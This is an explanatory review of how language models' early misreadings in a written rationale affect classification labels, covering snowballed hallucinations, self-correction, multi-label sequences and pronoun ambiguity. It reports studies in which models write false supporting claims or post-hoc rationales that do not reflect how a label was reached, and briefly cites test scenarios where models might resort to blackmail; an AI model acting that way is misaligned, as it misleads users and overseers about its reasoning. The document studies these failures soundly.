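# How an early misreading carries through to a language model's final label

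## How a language model writes its way to a label

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Researchers use these models to sort large collections of text into categories, for example news reports by type of protest, party manifestos by policy, and student answers by quality. Many of these projects also ask for a short explanation with each category. The model writes the explanation and the category in sequence, so a wrong interpretation in the first few words becomes part of the text it uses to compute everything after. The model sometimes corrects the mistake later, but other times the mistake carries through to the category. When both the explanation and the category are wrong, the early words may not have caused the wrong category, because both errors can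 have the same cause.

### Tokens and codebooks

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the prediction step to social scientists as a very large logistic regression. From the text so far the model computes a vector of features, h. Each token i in its vocabulary has a learned weight vector w_i, and the probability that token i comes next is

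exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the prompt asks whether a student's goal is specific or vague, the label is whichever of those words the model writes next.

Generation of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on all the tokens to its left. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps. The model can later contradict a token it has written but cannot delete it (masked diffusion models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel, are an exception). The model's own words also become input, just like the article or post it is labelling. At every token it computes an internal vector called a hidden state. Later tokens draw on the hidden states of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which works the same way on the source text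 and on the model's output. In use, the model continues its own text, although in training it was mostly given correct text to continue.

Social scientists define each label in a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) divides an entry into the label, a short definition, clarifications that add or exclude cases, and examples. Its entry for RIOT, from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, covers informal crowds that turn violent and violent clashes between sizeable groups, but generally excludes clashes with state forces. A mob that beats police officers after a gambling raid therefore goes under "violent political demonstration", although "riot" in the everyday sense fits it well.

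Models sometimes follow the everyday meaning of a label's name instead of its codebook definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in a codebook so that each appeared under the wrong label, then ran Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 news reports of US protests. Its labels matched the shuffled definitions 11% of the time and the original pairing 56% of the time. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the codebook. A model can also read the text correctly and still choose the wrong label because of the label's name.

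### Label-first and reason-first output

The explanation that accompanies a label is its rationale, and it can come before or after the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the terms predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict; label-first and reason-first are plainer. Halterman and Keith give a label-first example. Their prompt asked for the label alone, but Mistral-7B wrote VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION and then a paragraph justifying it. They took the first valid label in the output as the answer, so nothing in that paragraph could have affected the result. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, used the reason-first order. Their models marked errors in machine translations and propaganda techniques in news articles, and returned each finding as a record with named fields. The researchers made sure that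 the model wrote the reason field before the category field.

Developers can easily set the order of reasoning and label by accident. In a worked example from Fang and colleagues, a model scoring students' goals first answered in free text, going through the dialogue point by point and giving its score at the end. Their structured format then listed the score before the reasoning, and the output followed that order. In the Google developer forum thread *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer who had put "reasoning" before "primary_categories" found that the model wrote the categories first. Another user traced this to the software sorting the fields alphabetically. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) later announced that output would keep the developer's order.

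Write x for the text together with the codebook and instructions, z for the rationale and y for the label. In reason-first output,

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

The model draws a rationale given the text, then a label given the text and that rationale. In label-first output it draws the label straight from x, and the rationale cannot influence a label that precedes it. The overall chance of a label in reason-first output is a sum over every rationale the model might write:

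p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same decomposition and notes that this sum differs from the probability of the same answer when the model writes no reasoning. A model can therefore favour one label when it writes reasoning and another when it doesn't.

### The suspended sister

In an invented example, a post reads, "My sister told her manager that she was a bully. She was suspended the next day." On its own, the second sentence could refer to either woman. A few lines later, the post adds, "My sister is still at home without pay," which shows that the employer suspended the sister. The codebook has two labels. "Retaliation" applies when an employer penalises the person who complained, and "complaint upheld" applies when the employer acts against the person she complained about. The right label is therefore "retaliation",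 but a rationale that opens by saying the company suspended the manager leads naturally to "complaint upheld".

Suppose that, over many runs on this post, the rationale opens with the right reading 70% of the time, and that the label matches the opening reading 95% of the time, whichever reading that is. The sum over rationales then reduces to two terms:

p(retaliation | x) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68.

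A single run is right 68% of the time, though a majority vote over many runs would nearly always be right. Runs that open with the misreading and keep to it account for 28.5 percentage points (0.30 × 0.95) of the 32% error rate, or about 89% of the wrong labels. The other 3.5 points come from runs that open correctly and mislabel the post anyway. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 5% rate of recovery from a bad start. If that rate were 50%, a single run would be right more than 81% of the time.

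In this example the opening does influence the label, because the post is the same in every run and the runs differ only in which tokens the model drew. Labelling projects seldom have figures like these because they usually run each text once, often with the model's randomness setting at zero, as Fang and colleagues suggest for reproducibility. If a researcher ran a thousand different posts once each and found the same 70% and 95%, the pattern would not show that the written words influenced the label. Some posts are harder than others, and a hard post can lead to both a bad rationale and a bad label without one causing the other.

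### Three explanations of the same error

The written mistake may cause the label. On this account, the model's processing of the post left both readings open, sampling happened to produce "the manager", and the later tokens built on that reading. If sampling had produced the other reading, the label would have been different.

Alternatively, the model may misread the post before it writes anything. If the hidden states computed over the post already link the suspension to the manager, the opening sentence and the label both result from that link, and correcting the sentence would do little to change the label.

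The label may also have been settled before the model began writing the rationale. Perhaps the words "bully" and "suspended" close together were enough to favour "complaint upheld", and the model then wrote a rationale to fit. Such a rationale can look just like one that follows from a misreading. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), a model that was given a wrong label and had to explain it wrote a rationale that misstated what the text meant.

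Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction using causal graphs in *Correlation or Causation*, extending a scheme from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). In a causal chain, the prompt determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt determines both, and the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. An internal misreading and a settled label both have the common-cause structure, so telling all three explanations apart takes more than one experiment.

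### Changing the opening sentence

The main test keeps the post, codebook and instructions the same, changes the opening of the rationale, lets the model write the rest, and compares the labels. In the invented example, the model would choose "retaliation" after 95% of the openings in which the sister is suspended and 5% of those in which the manager is suspended. If the labels were the same after both openings, the cause of the label would be something before the opening.

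Fu and colleagues ran a version of this test with random content inserted into the written reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 4% on multiplication but stayed above 99% on addition. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it fell only from 68.8% to 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, lost accuracy on all six tasks they gave it, including a drop from 81% to 74% on LogiQA. Because dependence on the written steps varies by both task and model, a result from arithmetic may not hold for pronouns in workplace complaints.

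The method used to change a sentence also affects the result. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten insertions with sentences resampled from the model at the same point and filtered for the intended meaning. In scenarios where models might resort to blackmail, handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. The resampled sentences also had a much larger effect on the final decision. Handwritten text often reads as out of place, and the model ignores it or soon overrides it. If a hand-edited opening fails to change a label, the reason may therefore only be that the edit was poor.

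For the sister's post, it is better to sample a few hundred openings of the rationale, group them by who is described as suspended, and have the model continue each group to a label. This works only if the model produces both readings. If it always writes "the manager", the only option is to edit the sentence. Macar and colleagues also found that an idea they removed often returned several sentences later, so the tester has to check that the misreading stays out of the rest of the rationale.

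The researchers also tested resampling on a task close to labelling, in which the model Qwen3-8B read a résumé and answered yes or no to an interview. For each résumé and candidate name, they generated 500 reasoning traces, resampled once from every sentence, and measured how the rate of yes answers changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the answer strongly towards no. This is decent evidence that written sentences can affect a classification, although the researchers chose résumés on which the model's answers already varied.

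If the label doesn't depend on the opening, it may be predictable from the model's internal activations before the model writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) fitted simple linear probes to the activations of five small open models at the last token before the reasoning. On three of four yes/no tasks, the probes predicted the final answer well, with scores mostly above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, where the written reasoning generally helped most, the scores were 0.69 to 0.88. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This flipped answers, and in some traces the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One trace included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A reader who saw only that trace would think an early factual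 error had led to the wrong answer.

This evidence has limits. The push continued through the tokens of the answer, so some of the effect may be a direct bias on the answer, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. It also had little success on the one reasoning model they tried. An answer settled early can also change later. Removing the reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, which suggests that the models usually didn't need it to answer. Yet on one task, spotting anachronisms, substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers of every model. A handwritten opening that changes a label therefore shows that the text *can* affect the label, but not that it did so in the original run.

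Even when a probe predicts the label, the model may have misread the post or merely favoured a label. A quick way to investigate further is to ask the model, in a fresh prompt that mentions no labels, whom the employer suspended. If it answers "the manager", that suggests an internal misreading. If it answers "the sister" but still labels the post "complaint upheld" regardless of the opening, that suggests the label came first. Neither result is proof, because the fresh prompt changes the input.

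### Why it matters for large collections

In the invented example, every wrong label marks a case of retaliation as "complaint upheld". A thousand such posts would produce about 320 of these errors, and a study of how employers treat complaints would then be too favourable to employers. Fang and colleagues distinguish random labelling error, which typically weakens the relationships a study can detect, from systematic error like this, which can bias conclusions however large the sample.

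Labelling errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Those figures cover labelling errors from every source, and nobody has measured how much early misreadings contribute. Some of the other errors may come from the codebook. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) distinguish errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition. A more accurate model cannot remove the second kind. If the codebook doesn't specify whether paid leave counts as a penalty, a model that reads the sister's post correctly may still give it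 the wrong label.

Rationales can help to find gaps in a prompt even when they have no influence on the label. In a study by Fang and colleagues, a model scored students' goals on specificity alone, but it justified one inflated score by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable". The model gave the score before its reasoning, so that sentence could not have caused the error, but it showed the researchers that their prompt had left "specific" underdefined. After further revisions of this kind, agreement with the expert scores rose from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

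## Labels written before the explanation

When a model writes its label before its rationale, the label can influence the rationale. After a wrong label, a model often writes false statements to support it, including statements it rejects when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this effect snowballing and measured it in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Their questions all had yes-or-no answers, so each response was in effect a label followed by a rationale.

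### Primes, senators and flights

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. In one, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. In another, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. In the third, they listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. Most of the other responses gave an answer within a few words. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly.

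One of the numbers was 9677, which is prime. GPT-4 answered that it was not, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and the last digit alone shows the mistake, because an odd number times a number ending in 5 always ends in 5. The researchers opened a new session, without the earlier answer, and asked only whether 13 is a factor of 9677. GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

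Zhang and colleagues checked the wrong answers in all three sets by asking the model about its supporting claims in a new session, and counted a claim as snowballed if the model rejected it. On average, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%, although ChatGPT's rate varied from 37% on primes to 97% on flights. In one flight question, GPT-4 described a route of four real flights and one invented flight that joined two unconnected parts of the map. When asked about the invented flight alone, it answered that there was no such flight. The models repeated some false claims in the new session. For example, GPT-4 wrote both times that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. Zhang and colleagues did not count this claim as snowballed, since it looks like an ordinary gap in knowledge.

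They expected snowballing under two conditions. The first, "initial committal", is that the prompt leads the model to state its answer before explaining it. The second is that the problem is "inherently sequential", meaning that it takes more steps than the model can carry out while computing one token. In theory, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only highly parallel problems in a single step. Finding a route through a network of flights is not one of them unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. But this limit applies only above a certain problem size, and the senator questions mainly require a search through memory.

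Label-first prompts always meet the condition of initial committal. Many labelling tasks probably don't meet the other condition, since a model may well recognise an angry tweet in one step. The suspended sister's post is harder because the model has to connect a pronoun with a sentence several lines later. The snowballing rates for primes and flights are therefore a poor guide to the rate in labelling.

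### One correct answer per set

The correct answer is "Yes" for every prime and "No" for every senator and flight question. The researchers chose this deliberately, because a wrong answer then calls for a specific claim that they can check, such as a factor or a senator's name. As a result, the error rates don't measure how well a model separates primes from other numbers. A model that always wrote "No" would get all 500 primes wrong, but would score 50% on a set that was half primes.

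GPT-4 came close to this in March 2024, when Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) reran the questions for an extended version of the paper under the same title. GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. A model that tried and failed to test the numbers should get more than six right by luck.

The fixed answer also weakens the separate-session check for primes. "No" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer about the false factor, so a model with a strong lean towards "No" would appear to catch its own mistakes. The senator and flight results are better evidence, because the model had to write "Yes" first and then reject the supporting claim. In the original experiment, GPT-4 rejected 74% of its false claims about senators and 94% of those about flights.

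The researchers didn't swap the first token to test its effect directly. The causal claim is still plausible, at least for primes, since a model is unlikely to write a factorisation after "Yes, 9677 is prime."

### What step-by-step prompting changed

The researchers also added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which moved most of the reasoning ahead of the answer. Wrong answers became much rarer:

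| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58, and those containing a snowballed claim fell from 1,086 to 55. The paper's figure of about 95% is the snowballed share of the 58 remaining errors. For ChatGPT the paper gives an average of 44%, but that average gives two errors on primes, neither of them snowballed, the same weight as 139 errors on flights. In total, 123 of ChatGPT's 141 remaining errors were snowballed.

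Some of these errors began in the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and in the next step it chose the flight that didn't exist. Because ChatGPT wrote its reasoning first, the early mistake occurred in the explanation rather than the answer. Separate experiments test whether reason-first formats improve labels in practice.

The 2024 version found clearer limits to the step-by-step prompt. Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers snowballed. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early. A prompt that asks a model to check one post against several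 codebook categories has a similar form, but the researchers did not test one.

Llama 2 70B, an open model that was also tested, rejected 94% of its false claims in separate sessions, but neither step-by-step prompting nor beam search reduced its overall error rate. Beam search, which here kept ten candidate continuations instead of one, reduced errors on questions about primes but increased them on those about senators, and the average stayed at 67%.

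### Why false support follows a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models learn to continue text consistently, even when it contains a mistake. In the 2024 version, they added that published writing rarely shows its revisions, so training data contains few examples of writers correcting an error.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more formal account based on subsequences. A subsequence is a set of tokens that occur in a given order, though not necessarily side by side. The association between a subsequence s of the input and a piece of output o is

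Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears in the output | s appears in the input) / P(o appears in the output) ].

If the presence of s doubles the chance of o, then Ψ is log 2. On the assumption that subsequences contribute independently, the probability of o for a particular input x is given by

log P(o | x) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s),

where the sum runs over the subsequences in x. A false output wins when its associations add up to more than those of the correct output.

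Their example concerns a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El", a description that fits Elvis Crespo. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for the film but was not born in New York. The added sentence gives no reason to choose him, but its words are strongly associated with his name.

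Snowballing fits this pattern if the model's own answer works like the added sentence. Once "No" follows a question about primes, it should raise the probability of a factorisation. In a new session the "No" is absent, which would explain why the model then rejects the factor. Sun and colleagues present this part of their work as intuition, not proof. The independence assumption is unrealistic because subsequences overlap heavily, and the sentence about the film came from the researchers, not the model.

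### Whether newer models take back wrong answers

More recent experiments test whether a model corrects an error already in its output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, then let the model continue. The simplest error was 1 + 1 = 3. One model corrected this when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own response, the model ended the response without comment.

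Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's errors and 28% of the time after its own would have a gap of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a gap of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small gaps, and in some cases did slightly better after their own errors. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after 89% of planted errors with its reasoning mode on, but after only 4.5% with it off. A labelling project that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose most of the model's ability to recover from errors.

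Tsui traces the gap to training data. In several datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median number of markers was 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the gap by 89% on average, without any training. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

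Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues found much higher figures, 67% and 87%, but they asked directly about a single claim. A model can pass that kind of check and still miss the same error in a longer passage.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked only at mistakes that a model could recognise. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. The researchers collected such wrong answers from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, put each answer back into the model's response, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of the answers in one dataset and 15% in another. Qwen2.5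 7B retracted 11% and 3%, and Olmo 2 7B retracted 13% and 1.5%. They left out reasoning models, which they note often retract answers.

To find out why retractions were so rare, the researchers trained a linear probe on the models' internal activations to separate true from false answers to unrelated questions. They call its score the model's "belief" about an answer. The score only weakly predicted whether the test answers were correct, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. The activations often resembled those for a true answer even when the same model contradicted that answer in a separate prompt.

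Shifting the activations at the last token of the answer towards "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and shifting them the other way almost eliminated retractions. This is good evidence that the internal state at the answer controls what the model writes next. It also complicates the description of snowballing as a model defending something it knows to be false, because the relevant knowledge may not be active at that moment.

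A simpler obstacle to retraction is that the model often stops right after its answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 74% of cases on the politicians dataset. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, retractions rose from 26% to 57% of wrong answers. The same change made no difference on their other dataset, which asked for the children of named parents. A labelling prompt that requests only the label leaves no room for a retraction, and software that keeps the first valid label, as Halterman and Keith's did, would discard a retraction if the model made one.

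Snowballing also appears in longer text. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had newer open models write long factual answers with their reasoning modes off, and checked each claim against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter version. The rate of false claims after a true one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one, so the larger model made fewer new errors, but the relative increase after a false claim was greater. This is related to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors raise its later error rate.

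In conversations about images, looking at the source again can help a model recover from a false premise. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, planted one in the third turn of a six-turn dialogue. Accuracy fell sharply over the next turns, then recovered considerably when the last prompt told the model to look closely at the image again. The labelling equivalent would be to resend the original post with a question about it, but this has not been tested.

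### Several labels in sequence

Many codebooks allow more than one label per text. A tweet, for example, can express both anger and disgust. The model writes the labels one after another, so an early label can affect later ones even without a rationale.

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, recorded the probability of every label at each of these steps. They used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four datasets: tweets with 11 possible emotions (SemEval), online comments with emotions grouped into seven (GoEmotions), Reddit posts with six moral categories (MFRC), and synthetic puzzles about which objects are in which boxes. One label usually had nearly all the probability, particularly in the larger and fine-tuned models. After the model wrote that label, nearly all the probability moved to another one.

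When a model wrote more than one label, the second was often not the label it had ranked second at the first step. This happened in 48% to 69% of cases on the tweets, depending on the model, and in 22% to 50% on GoEmotions. In at least 78% of these mismatches on the tweets and at least 91% on GoEmotions, the model never wrote the label it had ranked second. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop.

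This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a tweet reads, "Great, my train is cancelled again," and at the first step the model gives "joy" a 50% probability and "anger" 45%. The two labels come from rival readings, with joy fitting the literal one and anger the sarcastic one. If the model writes "joy", the next label may well be "optimism", and the probability of "anger" may drop to almost nothing. If it writes "anger", "disgust" may follow. The 45% was the chance of starting with the sarcastic reading, not the chance that anger belonged in the set with joy. Ma and colleagues don't separate rival labels from compatible ones, so their figures don't measure how often an early misreading shapes the rest of a set. They also observed only the sequences the models produced, without swapping the first label for another.

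The figures show that first-token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence when several labels can apply. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so three labels that all certainly apply must share that total. A model that always lists "anger" before "disgust" could give "disgust" almost no probability at the first step and still write it next. This problem is smaller with a single label, but the probability is still only the chance that the model writes the label, which can be high even when the label is wrong.

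One remedy is to record each label's probability at every step and keep the highest value. Ma and colleagues compared the results with the share of human annotators who chose each label. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, using the highest value instead of a first-step estimate raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.39 on GoEmotions and from 0.51 to 0.63 on MFRC. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels found. The method needs no extra runs, but it cannot recover a label that the first choice suppressed at every later step.

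Asking about each label in a separate prompt avoids that dependence. This method scored slightly higher on GoEmotions (0.43) and lower on MFRC (0.51), and it would need 30 runs per text for a codebook with 30 labels. After training on labelled examples, a version of BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored higher than both methods, at 0.64 on GoEmotions and 0.82 on MFRC.

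## Misread pronouns and references

When a model writes an explanation before its label, it often begins by stating who did what. To do this, it has to work out which person or thing each pronoun refers to (its referent), a task called coreference resolution. When the text allows two referents, models often choose one without expressing doubt. Most of the experiments below measure this misreading without having the model assign a label, so they show how often the mistake could start but not how often it carries through.

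### Clear and ambiguous pronouns

*AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) presents a dataset of more than 96,000 English sentences in matched pairs. Most readers take "she" to be Emily in "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", but "she" could be either woman in "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian".

To resolve a pronoun, a reader finds the people it could refer to, rules out those of the wrong gender or number, and chooses among the rest by meaning. Both women fit here, so the choice depends on the verb. With "seen", the pronoun more likely refers to Emily, because Jessica would normally know whom she had seen. With "bored", it could also refer to Jessica, because she may not know that she bored Brian.

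Crowd workers chose the intended person in the clear sentences 68% to 92% of the time, depending on the sentence type. For the ambiguous sentences, most were unsure or marked the pronoun as ambiguous. "Clear" therefore means that readers strongly prefer one referent, though a longer text could still overturn that preference. Four of the five coreference programs that Yuan and colleagues tested treated clear and ambiguous sentences almost identically.

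### Choosing a referent or noticing ambiguity

In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave 1,930 of these sentences, 962 clear and 968 ambiguous, to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two models from 2024. Each model answered every sentence three times. Accuracy is the share of clear sentences for which the model named the intended person, and detection is the share of ambiguous sentences for which it expressed doubt.

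One prompt reused the human annotators' instructions, with five possible answers from "definitely" one person, through "mostly ambiguous", to "definitely" the other. When "probably" also counted as correct, GPT-4o scored 79.5% on the clear sentences, people 76.8% and Llama 43.1%. People's answers were much less certain on the ambiguous sentences, but the models' answers changed little. Repeated runs didn't reveal the ambiguity either, as GPT-4o gave consistent answers for 43% of clear sentences and 40% of ambiguous ones.

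The researchers then tried shorter prompts, most of which mentioned ambiguity or doubt:

| Prompt | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o detection | Llama accuracy | Llama detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and question only | 87.7% | 22.9% | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Answer "Ambiguous" if it is | 41.9% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Stop to consider if there is enough context | 37.3% | 89.7% | 61.5% | 44.4% |
| Wait, can the context resolve it? | 5.2% | 99.6% | 63.8% | 24.9% |
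| Do you have any doubt? | 35.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 3.5% |
| Think step by step, then answer or say "Ambiguous" | 17.1% | 93.3% | 42.9% | 75.2% |

No prompt produced high scores on both measures. The prompts mostly changed how readily a model answered "ambiguous", whatever the sentence. If a model answered "ambiguous" at a fixed rate regardless of the sentence, and otherwise always named the right person, its two scores would add up to 100. The highest total in the table is 127, for GPT-4o with the "stop" prompt. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, reached totals of 115 and 121 on the two prompts the researchers gave it.

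Shore and colleagues report that people scored 77% on accuracy and 78% on detecting ambiguity, for a total of 155. But "probably Emily" counts as correct on a clear sentence and as detection on an ambiguous one, so a person who always answered "probably" could do well on both. The models didn't have that option in the shorter prompts. If only "definitely" counts as correct, human accuracy falls to 51% and the total to 129, barely above GPT-4o's best. The size of the gap between models and people is therefore not well supported, though the trade-off within each model is.

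The top row of the table matters most for labelling, because a typical labelling prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. Without that mention, GPT-4o failed to flag about 77% of the ambiguous sentences, and Llama about 96%. A rationale for the suspended sister's post could then state as fact that the company suspended the manager, and a researcher checking it would see no sign of doubt.

The models also made more errors when the names and pronouns were female. On clear sentences, with only "definitely" counted as correct, GPT-4o scored 52% with male names and pronouns and 35% with female ones. Llama scored 48% and 29%, while people scored 53% and 49%. If the same difference occurred in real complaints, labels for complaints between women would be less reliable than those for complaints between men.

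### Explanations and wrong answers

The human instructions didn't ask for an explanation, but GPT-4o gave one for 11% of the clear sentences. It was right in 29.5% of those responses, compared with 45.1% of the responses without an explanation. Explaining may have caused some of the errors, or GPT-4o may have given explanations more often for harder sentences.

GPT-4o gave an explanation in 23% and 18% of responses on the two sentence types where it was least accurate, and in under 8% on the other two. Even if explaining had no effect on any answer, that mix would give an accuracy of roughly 38% with an explanation and 44% without. Sentences within each type also vary in difficulty. These figures count "probably Emily" as wrong, and a hesitant answer may be more likely to come with an explanation. Explanations that followed the answer could not have changed it. Llama explained about two-thirds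 of its answers and was almost equally accurate with or without an explanation.

A better test is to ask for reasoning on every sentence. When Shore and colleagues did this without mentioning ambiguity, GPT-4o's accuracy on the clear sentences rose from 87.7% to 90.0% and Llama's fell from 90.3% to 86.4%, so asking for reasoning does not always lower accuracy.

Step-by-step prompting may do more harm when the reference is ambiguous. In *It Depends* (2025), a step-by-step prompt that had the model first try to resolve the ambiguity with common sense reduced accuracy on ambiguous references from 81% to 44%. About half the time, the model answered for one possible referent and ignored the other, although it identified each correctly when asked about them individually. The step-by-step prompt in the table, which had the model check whether several people were equally possible, raised detection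 in both models. The content of the steps seems to matter more than their presence.

### Recent pronouns and stereotypes

Models also misread unambiguous references. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested pronoun fidelity, a model's ability to keep using the right pronoun for a person. For example, a text introduces a technician who goes by "they", mentions a customer who goes by "she", and ends "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." People filled such gaps correctly 99.8% of the time. Across 37 older models, adding one sentence about another person reduced accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. The German version of the test, *GRUFF* (2026), found a similarly large drop, although German marks gender on more words. Most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun.

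In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes inside ten open models. They considered the influence of the pronoun the text gives for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation. A formula combining all three influences closely matched the models' pronoun probabilities, with similarity scores of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Recency and stereotype seemed to contribute most, since dropping both usually worsened the match more than dropping the correct pronoun did. However, high scores are easy to get on this measure. For OLMo 2 13B, the correct pronoun alone scored 0.959, slightly better than all three influences together.

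Trinley and colleagues also switched off a single attention head in Qwen2.5 7B. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the researchers had linked this one to copying the latest pronoun. Accuracy on 50 test items rose from 46% to 90%, which is causal evidence that a recent pronoun can keep a model from choosing the right one. The models chose a single pronoun without first writing an explanation, so these errors are internal misreadings.

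Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six open models with versions trained on reasoning traces, mainly from mathematics, code and logic. The training raised accuracy on six pronoun datasets by a relative 31%, but most models still scored only just above chance where a chance level was available. Some of the gain came from following instructions better. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six with earlier instruction training, improved less at finding referents and got worse on some tests of reusing a pronoun.

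The best 2026 models do much better on real text. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had models and people classify "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. Kimi K3, an open model with access to web search, scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators with a language background, although one student reached 95.7% on a subset. Hartmann excluded comments in which "they" was perfectly ambiguous, so the result shows that current models can choose a referent well, but not whether they can detect when the text doesn't support a choice.

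### A criticism of mapping technology

Models can misread references to things in the same way they misread pronouns. *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (Nishikawa and Koshiba, 2024) gives an early example. Nishikawa and Koshiba used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to label 181 citations in academic papers by purpose: background, comparison, criticism, evidence or use.

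One passage described how technical devices are used to suppress political debate and cited a 1997 paper by Lupton and Mather as one of the works documenting this. The next sentence objected that "this use of GIS and mapping" worsens existing inequalities (GIS is software for geographic data). ChatGPT labelled the citation as criticism, but the correct label was background.

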